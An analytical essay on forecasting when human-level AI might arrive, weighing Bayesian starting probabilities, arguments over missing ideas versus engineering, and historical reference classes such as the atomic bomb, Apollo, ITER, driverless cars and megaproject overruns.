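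Decades of failure to build AGI, often cited to support very low probabilities, only modestly lower a starting probability that is already small. If p is 1/300, 70 failures reduce the chance for the next year only to 1 in 370. Somebody whose starting probability is far below Davidson's must have expected AGI to be extremely hard before anyone tried to build it, so the reasons for that belief need checking.

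### Counting research and computation

Calendar years may be the wrong unit for counting attempts, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one attempt. He estimated from the growth in published papers that AI research was growing at about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. Faster growth means more attempts per year, so his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he instead counted each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run, the estimate was 15%.

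His overall estimate gave equal starting weight to all three methods and a 10% weight to AGI being impossible. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. For 2036, his low estimate was 1%, with p at 1/1000 and no weight on computation. His high estimate was 18%, with p at 1/100 and most of the weight on late start dates.

In 2021, Karnofsky put the probability at more than 10% by 2036 and about two-thirds by 2100. Moving from Davidson's figures to these takes likelihood ratios of only about 1.3 and 8, respectively, so Karnofsky had good reason to say that the burden of proof wasn't enormous. But he was defending forecasts over several decades, and his argument doesn't apply to a claim about the next four years.

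The 8% is also out of date, because it was the chance over the 16 years from 2020. Davidson calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. But computation has grown faster than under his lower assumption, which was that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 2,000 times as much computation as the largest in 2020. At 3.6-fold growth a year, the rate Scott Alexander takes from Epoch AI in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the largest run would have reached that level in 2026.

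Davidson's formula can be adjusted for this by counting factors of ten in computation instead of years. The middle settings for one of his methods imply even odds of AGI once computation has grown by about 27 factors of ten from its 1956 level. The largest run had grown by nearly 18 by 2020, and would reach about 21 by the end of 2026 and 23 by the end of 2030 if growth continued at 3.6-fold a year. The starting probability of AGI by the end of 2030 is then about 4.4%, four times the figure from counting years. Raising it to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 22 instead of 92.

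The 4.4% starting probability already accounts for the growth in computation, so someone who starts there can't cite bigger training runs as a further reason to expect AGI by 2030. They can still cite what the resulting systems can do.

### What "not soon" owes

Anyone whose probability differs from the starting one needs evidence for the difference, including people who think AGI is a long way off. Forecasting has no equivalent of the law in a trial, which decides which side has to prove its case and what happens if the evidence is thin.

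Sceptics need very little evidence for near dates. If the starting probability of AGI by the end of 2030 is 1.1%, someone who says 0.5% needs evidence that is only about twice as likely if AGI won't arrive by then as if it will. Someone who says 0.1% needs a ratio of about 11. Sceptics need stronger evidence for longer periods. Starting from Davidson's 20% for 2100, someone who says 1% needs a ratio of about 25, which is more than someone who gives even odds of AGI by 2030 needs when starting from the computation-based estimate.

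Alexander accuses many sceptics of overlooking this. His example is Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast based on how much computation AGI might require. He says many of its critics noticed that the model could be wrong and concluded that they could go on believing nothing unusual would happen. He calls this reasoning the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". If the model is wrong, AGI could arrive earlier than it predicts as well as later. He thinks the model's main error made its predicted date too late.

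The charge of treating uncertainty as support is fair against anyone who moves from "this model is unreliable" to "AGI is decades away". A flaw in a model brings its likelihood ratio closer to 1, which moves the reader's estimate back towards the starting probability but not below it. The charge doesn't apply to a critic who finds all the evidence for AGI by 2030 worthless and therefore stays at a starting probability of about 1%. The people who claim 50% still have to supply the evidence.

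A sceptic could justify a probability well below the starting one by showing that AGI requires several separate achievements and that more than one is still missing. Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by 2036, using Laplace's p of 1/2 for each achievement and 64 years of failure. It was 20% with one achievement missing, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. Going from one to three lowers the odds as much as evidence against AGI by 2036 with a likelihood ratio of about 31.

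The calculation works only if the missing achievements are independent, meaning that solving one doesn't make the others easier. Davidson calls that a strong assumption. In his model, even if researchers had solved 997 problems out of 1,000, the last three would look just as hard as if they had solved none. A sceptic who relies on this argument therefore has to name the missing achievements and explain why progress on one wouldn't help with the rest.

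## Whether an idea is missing or only engineering remains

A sceptic who names a missing achievement is usually claiming that AI researchers lack an idea. Most people who expect human-level AI soon think that existing methods will be enough if developed further. If they are right, an early date needs much less evidence, because people can estimate how long engineering will take far better than they can predict when a discovery will happen.

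### What a working theory is worth

Some people argue for a late date by comparing human-level AI with commercial nuclear fusion. Physicists understand the laws that govern fusion, and an international consortium has tens of billions of dollars to build ITER, an experimental reactor that most specialists expect to release more energy than it takes in. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence, and many doubt that any existing design will lead to human-level AI. Those who make this argument conclude that if fusion power is still years away despite these advantages, human-level AI must be at least as far off.

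Some versions of the comparison with fusion add that AI projects have budgets of only tens of millions of dollars, which is badly out of date. The two problems also differ in what makes them hard. Uncontrolled fusion has worked since the first hydrogen bomb, and the hard part is keeping it steady enough to run a power station. A working AI system might not need such delicate control to keep running. On the other hand, fusion happens in every star, while general intelligence is known to have appeared on only one planet.

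Fusion also shows that a goal can remain distant even when the theory is good. Physicists have understood fusion for generations and still can't sell electricity from it. Some well-understood projects never happen. Nazi Germany planned to link Europe's cities with a railway on three-metre tracks, which needed no dramatic new technology, but nobody built it.

In *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans makes a more careful comparison, with the Apollo programme. Its engineers had theories of gravity and rockets and knew how far away the Moon was, so they could work out what would happen if they made a rocket 25% bigger. Nobody can do the same for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because nobody knows why they work so well or how far they have to go. In a shorter newspaper version, which Today in the Markets reposted, Evans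 adds that physicists had a theory of nuclear fission, but nobody has one of AGI. He answers "Maybe, yes!" to the question of whether bigger models will get there, and he doesn't conclude that AGI is far off.

A theory can help a forecaster with three separate questions, and Apollo, fusion and AI differ on them.

| Question | Apollo | Fusion power | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it possible? | Yes, from known physics | Yes, from known physics | Almost certainly, since brains manage it and no known law rules out a machine |
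| Which route leads there? | A rocket whose performance engineers could calculate | Perhaps a reactor like ITER, though specialists don't agree that it leads to useful power | In dispute |
| How long will it take? | Physics gave the distance but no schedule | Physics gives no schedule | No theory gives a distance or a schedule |

Physics did not give a completion date for Apollo or for fusion power, and Apollo met its deadline while fusion has missed many. A theory can still greatly reduce how much other evidence a forecast needs if it shows that a particular route will work. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 95% chance that human-level AI is possible, a 50% chance that the current route leads there if it is, and a 60% chance of finishing within five years if the route works. Multiplying these gives a 28.5% chance of success within five years. Proof that human-level AI is possible would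 raise this only to 30%, but proof that the route works would raise it to 60%, the same increase that evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 4 would produce.

### Grind and insight

Armstrong and colleagues call the two kinds of work grind and insight. Grind means applying effort and resources to a problem with confidence that they will be enough. Insight means finding a new and unexpected idea that the project can't succeed without. They treat the distinction as one of degree, since most projects need some of each.

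People can often predict the progress of steady, incremental work quite well. Project managers are good at estimating how long a project will take, at least when they aren't directly involved in it. Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of transistors on a chip, followed a fairly smooth curve because so many engineers worked on so many problems that their successes and failures averaged out. Predicting insight is much harder. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, since the nineteenth century, and nobody can say when one of them will prove it. If building human-level AI requires that kind of insight, any date for it needs very wide error bars.

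Armstrong and colleagues warn that a forecast based on grind, such as one that extends a smooth curve, is more accurate than one that allows for missing ideas only if someone has first made a good case that grind is enough. An expert might say that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power, and use Moore's law to find the year they will reach it. But the claim that this much power will produce AI is still the expert's own judgement.

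In 2014 they thought that forecasts of whole brain emulation (simulating a scanned brain) were among the few to argue convincingly that only engineering remained. Emulation could work even if nobody understood intelligence, because the engineers would be copying a working brain. The 2026 forecasts that give reasons mostly rely on language models, so they need a separate argument that engineering will be enough without a new idea.

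### Brains and trends as substitutes for theory

People who expect human-level AI soon often cite the human brain as proof that it is possible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks it impossible, but few forecasters do. Davidson gave impossibility a 10% weight, and removing it would raise his chance of AGI by 2036 only from 8% to about 9%.

Brains also provide some evidence about how AGI might be built. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. That supports a very broad family of designs, but it supports LLMs in particular less, because people learn from far less data than any current AI system. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer, uses driving as an example. Its author needed 50 supervised hours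 to qualify for a driving test in Florida, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation.

Brains are poor evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Evolution produced them by trying an enormous number of variations over a very long time, so their existence doesn't show that people can find an equivalent design quickly.

Measured trends are a better substitute for theory. An LLM's errors in predicting text fall predictably as developers add computation and data. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by 10%. Three such increases would cut it by 27%, and a company could use that figure to plan a training run, much as Apollo's engineers could calculate the effect of a bigger rocket. But nobody knows what level of error corresponds to human-level AI.

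Evans made a similar objection in 2024, when he wrote that nobody could plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and see when the lines would meet. METR's measurements of task length have since come close to doing this for software work. Forecasters still have to decide what level of performance counts as human-level. Kokotajlo changed his threshold because one new model had impressed him.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a trend by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law does well on this test, at least in a world with free markets, because it is hard to think of one missing person or invention that would have stopped it. Progress in LLMs looks more fragile. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explains why in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with his colleague Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

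Demski thinks each training method has a ceiling. A model that only learns to predict human writing can at best match the writing people produce in large quantities. In 2022, OpenAI released a chatbot that it had also trained on people's judgements of its answers, which raised the ceiling to the quality people can recognise. In 2024, OpenAI added training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. This raised the ceiling again, because the model could learn from its own successful attempts.

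If nobody had thought of these methods, progress would probably have slowed. The upward trend in LLM capabilities therefore depended on new ideas as well as engineering, and extending it assumes that ideas of similar size will keep coming. That seems reasonable for a few years, given how recently the last two arrived. The trend is weaker evidence that a much bigger idea would arrive by the forecast date, or that human-level AI won't require one.

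### What might be missing

The evidence sceptics cite most often is a survey of researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, for a report published in March 2025. According to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the report, said companies had made vast investments in scaling without a comparable effort to understand what was going on.

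Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 67% of the respondents were academic and 19% corporate. Academics have less to gain than company staff from talking up current methods, but they also see less of the newest systems. AAAI (2025) reports that 75% of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI was impeding research. If they are right, it is hard for optimists and sceptics alike to judge how close current methods are to AGI.

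Several sceptics have tried to name what is missing. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the main gaps that AAAI's panel found, including long-term planning, causal reasoning, interaction with the physical world, and a structured memory of past events. The panel also said the systems can't learn continuously. Developers train an LLM and then stop changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can use notes or earlier messages, but it doesn't build lasting skill from its work, as a new employee would.

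The essay *Continual Learning* calls continual learning the missing piece of AGI. It cites a 2025 attempt to measure AI against the full range of human mental abilities, which found essentially no progress on long-term memory storage. The essay concludes that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive while this piece is missing. That conclusion is too strong, because people can put a probability on an event without knowing how it will happen. The range of plausible dates should still be wide.

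It is also unclear whether continual learning needs a new idea. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that the obstacle is mainly economic, because a company that replaces its model every few months has little reason to let the old one keep learning. Another replied that developers would have to train a model for continual learning from the start. A third pointed out that partial success might not be useful. A system that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that an employee picks up in five or ten. Developers could therefore make progress for years before any customer noticed.

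Other proposed gaps are even harder to test. Yuan Cao, a former Google DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that LLMs can't invent truly new things. His start-up, Unreasonable Labs, combines LLMs with explicit rules and concepts. The company says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet based on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to an ordinary LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, and its design looked similar to their untrained eyes. Scientists had already published papers on such structures, so neither result shows whether a system can come up with something new.

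Research on how LLMs represent the world is also mixed. In 2022, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They found a representation of the board inside the model, which it used to choose moves. In a later study, models gave almost perfect driving directions for New York City, but the models' internal maps contained impossible routes. A model can evidently perform well with or without an accurate representation of the world.

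Some sceptics can't identify the missing piece. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* mentions memory, judgement and insight as possibilities, but admits to not knowing what is missing. It argues that something must be, because AI still can't do many things. This is honest, but it provides little evidence that researchers need a new idea, since a system that simply isn't good enough yet would also fail at many things.

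Benson-Tilsen argues more generally that a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas and that people have found only a few of them. He asks those who expect AGI soon why success on many new tasks implies that AI will soon succeed at truly novel ones, and he says he rarely gets a clear answer. According to Benson-Tilsen, Demski gives about even odds to rapidly self-improving AI by 2029. Demski first replied that LLMs had gone from writing like primary-school pupils in 2018 to writing like graduate students in 2024, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at human level.

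Benson-Tilsen answered that the models learn mostly from human writing, so it would be no coincidence if they stopped there. Demski accepted that this defeats the argument as he had stated it, so he turned to the newer training methods and their higher ceilings. He also doubted that LLMs inherently need huge amounts of data. Participants in the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, matched the language ability of GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, using about as much text as a person learns from.

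Someone who attended an earlier live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole, because Demski can suggest a fix for every weakness Benson-Tilsen names, but after enough rounds he should expect more that nobody has named yet. Demski replied that researchers can try again whenever they fail, and that they don't need to fix everything because an AI that is good enough at AI research could take over the remaining work.

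Unlimited attempts are a good reason to expect eventual success, but each attempt takes time. If five unknown obstacles remain and each takes a year to overcome, a forecast of 2029 will be wrong even if researchers overcome them all. The early date therefore depends mostly on the second part of Demski's reply, that AI will soon be able to do much of the research itself.

### How long a new idea would take

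Alexander argues that human-level AI could arrive soon even if LLMs are a dead end. He estimates the wait for a new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different approach, with Lindy's law. This is a rule of thumb which holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If the last comparable advance was a years ago, the rule gives:

chance of another within t years = t ÷ (a + t)

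The transformer, the design behind LLMs, was nine years old in 2026. The chance of another advance as big within three years is therefore 3 ÷ (9 + 3), or 25%. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is about 25% within five years. He adds that the number of researchers has grown quickly, so the wait could be shorter.

His formula is almost the same as Laplace's rule and is just as unreliable when little time has passed. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given an 89% chance of another advance of that size by 2026, but by Alexander's own count there hasn't been one. His list of landmarks suggests a lower rate. If the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered neural network), deep learning and the transformer all count as big enough, there have been three in the 70 or so years since the first neural networks, or roughly 4% a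 year. The next big advance may also not be the one that human-level AI needs.

Researchers would then have to develop the idea. Alexander expects this to be quick. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, argues that even if somebody found the right paradigm soon, developing it into AGI would almost certainly take more than seven years.

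The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Bouchard that LLMs were the subject of a paper or two in 2018, and that seven years later companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them and they could pass almost any written exam. Bouchard answered that a lot of progress isn't necessarily enough, since LLMs had not become AGI in that time. Another commenter doubted that tools built for LLMs would help much with a very different approach.

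Byrnes's example is good evidence against near-certainty that seven years is too short, but it doesn't show that seven years is likely to be enough. A commenter on his essay *Foom and Doom 1* wrote that running as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime may now cost about $200,000, and perhaps $30,000 in five years, which will let many more researchers test ideas at that scale. The commenter still thought that cheaper computation and more research shouldn't by themselves raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

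### What changed in 2026

Some of the sceptics' evidence is out of date. In October 2025, Bouchard wrote that LLMs were terrible at tasks that require them to act on their own, such as using a computer, and didn't expect them to improve rapidly. By mid-2026, Transformer reported that LLMs carried out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight, and that there was little hard evidence that scaling would soon stop working. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September also makes it harder to argue that these systems always fail at unfamiliar tasks.

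These results should raise anyone's estimate of the chance that known methods are enough, but how much depends on which idea they thought was missing. Anyone who predicted that LLMs would never manage long tasks was wrong and should revise a lot. People who think continual learning is missing can keep most of that view, because a system can do well on these tests without gaining any lasting skill from them.

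Well-informed people continued to disagree. Hassabis put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, both doubt that scaling LLMs is enough, and each raised over $1 billion for a start-up that is trying another approach. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs. The investments are only weak evidence that LLMs will fall short, since an investor can sensibly back a project with a 10% chance of an enormous return. They are better evidence that more people with large budgets are now looking for any missing idea.

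LLMs might also find the missing idea themselves. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, says that scaling doesn't have to solve continual learning directly if it produces an AI researcher that can. He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks LLMs will struggle to go beyond the current paradigm. OpenAI is more optimistic and wants an automated researcher by March 2028.

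### Turning the dispute into a probability

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the dispute matters for a date. Let q be the probability that known methods are enough. If they are, suppose there is a 60% chance that they produce human-level AI within five years. If they aren't, suppose the missing idea has a 5% chance of arriving each year and then takes three years to develop.

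For human-level AI to arrive within five years by the slower path, somebody has to find the idea in the first two. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The overall probability is therefore:

chance within five years = q × 60% + (1 − q) × 9.75%

The last column of the table shows what happens if ideas come faster, with a 10% chance each year and only one year of development. This is closer to Alexander's view, since Lindy's law gives a 10% chance that an advance as big as the transformer will arrive in the next year.

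| Probability that known methods are enough (q) | Human-level AI within five years | The same, if ideas come faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 47% |
| 0.24 | 22% | 41% |

Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.24 cuts the five-year probability by more than half if new ideas come slowly, but by less than a third if they come fast. People who agree with Alexander about new paradigms therefore have less reason to argue about whether LLMs are enough. If two ideas are missing and researchers can't find the second until they have the first, the slower path adds almost nothing within five years, and the five-year probability at a q of 0.5 drops from 35% to 30%.

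The calculation treats the two paths as separate, which they may not be. If LLMs fall short of human-level AI but become good researchers, the yearly chance of finding the missing idea could rise well above 5%.

The lowest value of q in the table is the share of AAAI's respondents who did not call success unlikely. That share is not the probability that scaling will work, because respondents who chose "unlikely" might have meant 5% or 40%. If the 76% who chose it would on average give scaling a 5% chance and the other 24% would give it 50%, the overall average is 16%. With averages of 20% and 70% it is 32%, and with 40% and 90% it is 52%. All three are consistent with the published result, and they lead to five-year probabilities of 18%, 26% and 36%, respectively.

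Even the respondents' average probability wouldn't be q, because they answered a narrower question. A researcher could expect more computing power and data alone to fail, but expect known methods to succeed with improvements like those of 2022 and 2024. That researcher would be among the 76% and still have a high q. Averaging their answers also doesn't give people knowledge they lack. Evans compares it to surveying theologians to become certain about the nature of God.

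The survey gives even less support to very low probabilities. Bouchard cites it as one reason to put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%. Suppose known methods, if they are enough, have only a 10% chance of producing AGI by then. A total below 0.1% would still require q to be below 1%, far more pessimistic than "unlikely". Bouchard's definition of AGI makes the low figure somewhat easier to defend because it requires learning from as few examples as a person does.

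## How past projects with and without a known theory kept to schedule

If engineering is easier to predict than discovery, projects that began with a working theory should have finished closer to their forecast dates than projects that began without one. Five well-known cases allow a rough test. In the last column of the table, 1 means the forecast was exact and 2 means the work took twice as long as forecast. The ITER figures assume that its current plan holds.

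| Goal | Theory at the start | Forecast | Outcome | Time taken ÷ time forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material for one atomic bomb | Good | July 1941: by the end of 1943 | First test in July 1945 | 1.6 |
| Atomic bombs in quantity | Good | November 1941: three or four years | Two used in August 1945 | About 1 |
| People on the Moon | Good | May 1961: before 1970 | July 1969 | 0.95 |
| ITER's first operation | Good | 2006: in 2016 | 2034 on current plans | 2.8 |
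| ITER's use of full fusion fuel | Good | 2016: in 2035 | 2039 on current plans | 1.2 |
| Driverless cars for ordinary people | Poor | 2012: within five years | October 2020, in one area | 1.6 |
| Powered flight | Partial | 1901: not for 50 years | December 1903 | 0.05 |

### The atomic bomb and Apollo

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard helped warn the US government about atomic weapons. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that Szilard could not have told the government that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. That seems right for 1939, but two committees made forecasts in 1941 that were close to the actual date.

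By then physicists could calculate much more. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* described a uranium bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite. Britain's MAUD Committee, which began studying the idea that spring, estimated that a bomb needed about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. It then asked industrial firms how long they would need to produce the material. They expected to have enough for the first bomb by the end of 1943 if no major unforeseen difficulty arose, according to the report's text at the Nuclear Museum. A history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, gives the committee's estimate as about two years.

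In 1941, Britain's MAUD Committee estimated that the material for the first atomic bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The first test came about 18 months after that date. Separating uranium-235 was the slow step, because nobody had done it on an industrial scale. The Hiroshima bomb also contained roughly 50 kilograms of uranium-235, five times the committee's figure.

An American committee made a more accurate forecast. In a report held by the National Security Archive, it warned that atomic bombs might dominate warfare within a few years, and it expected a significant number of them in three or four years if the country made every possible effort. The United States dropped two in August 1945, three years and nine months after the report.

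The condition about effort mattered a great deal. MAUD had estimated that its plant would cost about £5 million. The American project spent about $2 billion, roughly 100 times as much at the wartime exchange rate, and built plants for several production methods at once because nobody knew which would work. A forecaster could use physics to work out how much material a bomb needed, but had to guess how much a government would spend on making it.

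Apollo had both the theory and the money. NASA received over 4% of federal spending in its peak year. In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to putting a man on the Moon before the decade ended, and Apollo 11 landed with five months to spare, even though a fire in 1967 killed three astronauts and stopped crewed flights for about 20 months. But NASA's planners in 1961 had been working towards a landing in 1967, so the programme missed its internal target by about two years.

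### Fusion

Fusion researchers also had good physics, and they missed their dates by much more. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that within two decades somebody would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled way. Seventy years later, experimental machines can do this briefly, but no power station runs on fusion.

When ITER's founders set up the organisation in 2006, they expected first plasma (the first hot, electrically charged gas in the machine) in 2016. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that this date moved to 2019, then 2020 and then 2025. The current plan is to begin operation in 2034.

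The move from 2025 to 2034 overstates the latest delay, because ITER changed the milestone as well as the date. First plasma in 2025 would have been a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine, whereas ITER plans to have a much more complete machine by 2034. Delays were shorter for two milestones that stayed the same. According to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), full magnetic energy moved from 2033 to 2036, and the use of deuterium and tritium, the fuel for ITER's main experiments, moved from 2035 to 2039.

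ITER blamed its delays on the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, quality problems that needed repairs, and optimistic planning. None of these is a gap in the theory of fusion. ITER had already moved first plasma from 2016 to 2025 before the pandemic began, so the pandemic can't explain that delay.

The project has kept to its new plan so far. ITER (2025) reported that it was somewhat ahead of schedule and had spent less than planned. ITER (2026) reported that the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core was installed in July 2026, almost six months early. The last core component arrived in October, but the 2034, 2036 and 2039 dates haven't changed, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*.

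"Ahead of schedule" here means ahead of the 2024 schedule. ITER's first operation will be 18 years later than planned in 2006. A forecaster who keeps revising a date can also look accurate this way, so it helps to keep the original date as well as the latest one.

### Driverless cars and powered flight

Developers of driverless cars had no theory of how a machine could handle everything that happens on a road. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast and only in part of the Phoenix area.

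Self-driving cars had already given impressive demonstrations by 2005, when five vehicles drove themselves around a 132-mile desert course. Developers still had a long list of rare situations to deal with, and nobody knew how many a car had to handle before it could do without a driver. People who extrapolate from an AI system's best demonstrations face the same difficulty.

Powered flight arrived much sooner than even Wilbur Wright expected. In a 1908 speech, which Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives his prediction as a thousand years. The speech is the better source because the figure is Wilbur's own, though he was recalling a remark from seven years before.

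The same website says that the New York Times "confidently asserted" in 1903 that flight would take a million years, but the passage it quotes reads more like a joke than a forecast. The passage compares engineers with the evolution of birds, arrives at one to ten million years, and calls the weight and strength of materials "little drawbacks and embarrassments".

Wilbur had better reasons for his pessimism. According to *The Wright Brothers*, an older history, he and Orville had gathered all the published theory they could find. But their 1901 glider produced much less lift than the published figures implied. That winter they tested about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and worked out better figures. Wilbur was most discouraged just before this work, which solved the problem.

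Money didn't make up for missing knowledge. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, received $50,000 from the US War Department to build an aeroplane. The aeroplane crashed on launch nine days before the Wrights flew theirs. The Wrights had paid for their work with the profits of their bicycle business.

The date of the Wrights' success shifts by about two years depending on the milestone chosen. Their best flight in December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. By October 1905 they had a practical aeroplane that could turn and stay up for half an hour, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*, though the press and public still knew nothing about it.

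These cases give some support to the claim that engineering is more predictable. Projects with good theory took between 0.95 and 2.8 times as long as forecast. Those without it took between 0.05 and 1.6 times as long, so the worst forecast was off by a factor of about 20. But most of the forecasts made with good theory were still too early, and seven forecasts are too few to establish a general rule.

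### How late ordinary projects run

Experiments give better evidence about routine lateness. The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 30% met their prediction. The students also gave a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and just over half missed that one too.

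The students' predictions were still informative, because those who expected to take longer generally did. The correlation was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. A forecaster who is always too optimistic may therefore still be right about which of two milestones will come first.

The students were also overconfident. In a second experiment, on shorter tasks, they were on average 74% certain that they would finish their academic projects by the date they gave, but only 37% did. Of the 62 students who had an outside deadline, 81% met it, but only 39% finished by the date they had predicted. Apollo's record looks similar, since NASA met its public deadline but missed an earlier internal target.

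Buehler and colleagues then tried to correct the bias. They had some students describe how a computer assignment might go the way their earlier assignments had, before predicting when they would finish it. These students predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. But their individual predictions were off by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who got no prompt. Some now guessed too late and others too early, so the errors cancelled out. Adding time to a forecast because similar projects ran late can correct the average, but individual forecasts may be no more accurate.

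When students predicted how long somebody else would take, they made the opposite mistake and overestimated. The planning fallacy is therefore a reason to add time to a company's forecast of its own work, such as OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028, but not to the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050, because most of the panel aren't forecasting their own work.

Large projects run late as well. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, a review of projects that typically cost a billion dollars or more, Flyvbjerg (2014) estimated that about one in ten finishes on schedule, one in ten keeps to its budget, and one in ten delivers the promised benefits. He multiplied these rates to conclude that about one project in a thousand succeeds on all three counts. That calculation treats the three as independent, but he also says that delays cause cost overruns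 and reduce benefits, so the true figure is probably higher, though it can't exceed one in ten.

The size of the delay depends on the type of project. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian dam, gives a median schedule overrun of 27% for hydroelectric dams and an average of 42%, which is higher because a few dams were very late. Only nuclear power plants had a significantly worse record. Their average overrun was 65%, according to Flyvbjerg's 2023 book, as quoted on the blog energyskeptic in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. One in five of the projects in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) took more than twice as long as planned.

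Planners don't seem to have learned from this record. Eight in ten large dams finished late, and *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) found no evidence that schedule estimates had improved over time. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports the same for cost estimates, based on 258 transport projects over 70 years. Nearly all of these figures come from databases that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues built, so they don't independently confirm each other.

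It isn't obvious which type of project AI development resembles. The Lowy Institute's *Why big projects fail* summarises Flyvbjerg's ranking of project types by cost overruns, in which solar and wind power have some of the smallest and IT has some of the largest. AI is a kind of IT, but its developers train new models every few months and can learn from each one, unlike the builders of a dam.

The choice of project type makes only a modest difference to the forecast. Suppose a developer has a four-year plan to build human-level AI by the end of 2030. With the average overrun for dams, the plan would take 5.7 years, and with the average for nuclear plants it would take 6.6. Based on the nuclear waste comparison, it would have a one in five chance of taking more than eight. To finish in 2050, it would need an overrun of 500%. Ordinary delays can therefore explain a gap of several years between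 two forecasts, but hardly a gap of two decades. Someone who thinks 2030 is two decades too early needs another reason, such as that a necessary idea is still missing.

### Waiting for an idea

Mathematics provides some of the best data on how long new ideas take to arrive. AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the results fit a half-life of 117 years, so about half of these conjectures are still open 117 years after being proposed. The estimate accounts for conjectures that remain unresolved.

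The yearly hazard rate follows from the half-life:

yearly chance of a solution = 1 − 2^(−1/117) = 0.59%

That is about 1 in 170, the figure Davidson used for this reference class. It implies a 5.8% chance of a solution within ten years.

A constant rate also means that, unlike in Davidson's model of AGI, past failures don't lower the chance of success, so a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one.

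On these numbers, a new conjecture has a 10% chance of being resolved within 18 years and a 10% chance of staying open for more than 389, so even a perfect forecaster would have to give a very wide range. By contrast, planners of dams and nuclear plants who know how long past projects took can usually estimate a new project's duration to within a factor of two or three.

Bergal warns that the sample is biased. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the rate look too high. They may also remember the hardest conjectures best, which would make it look too low.

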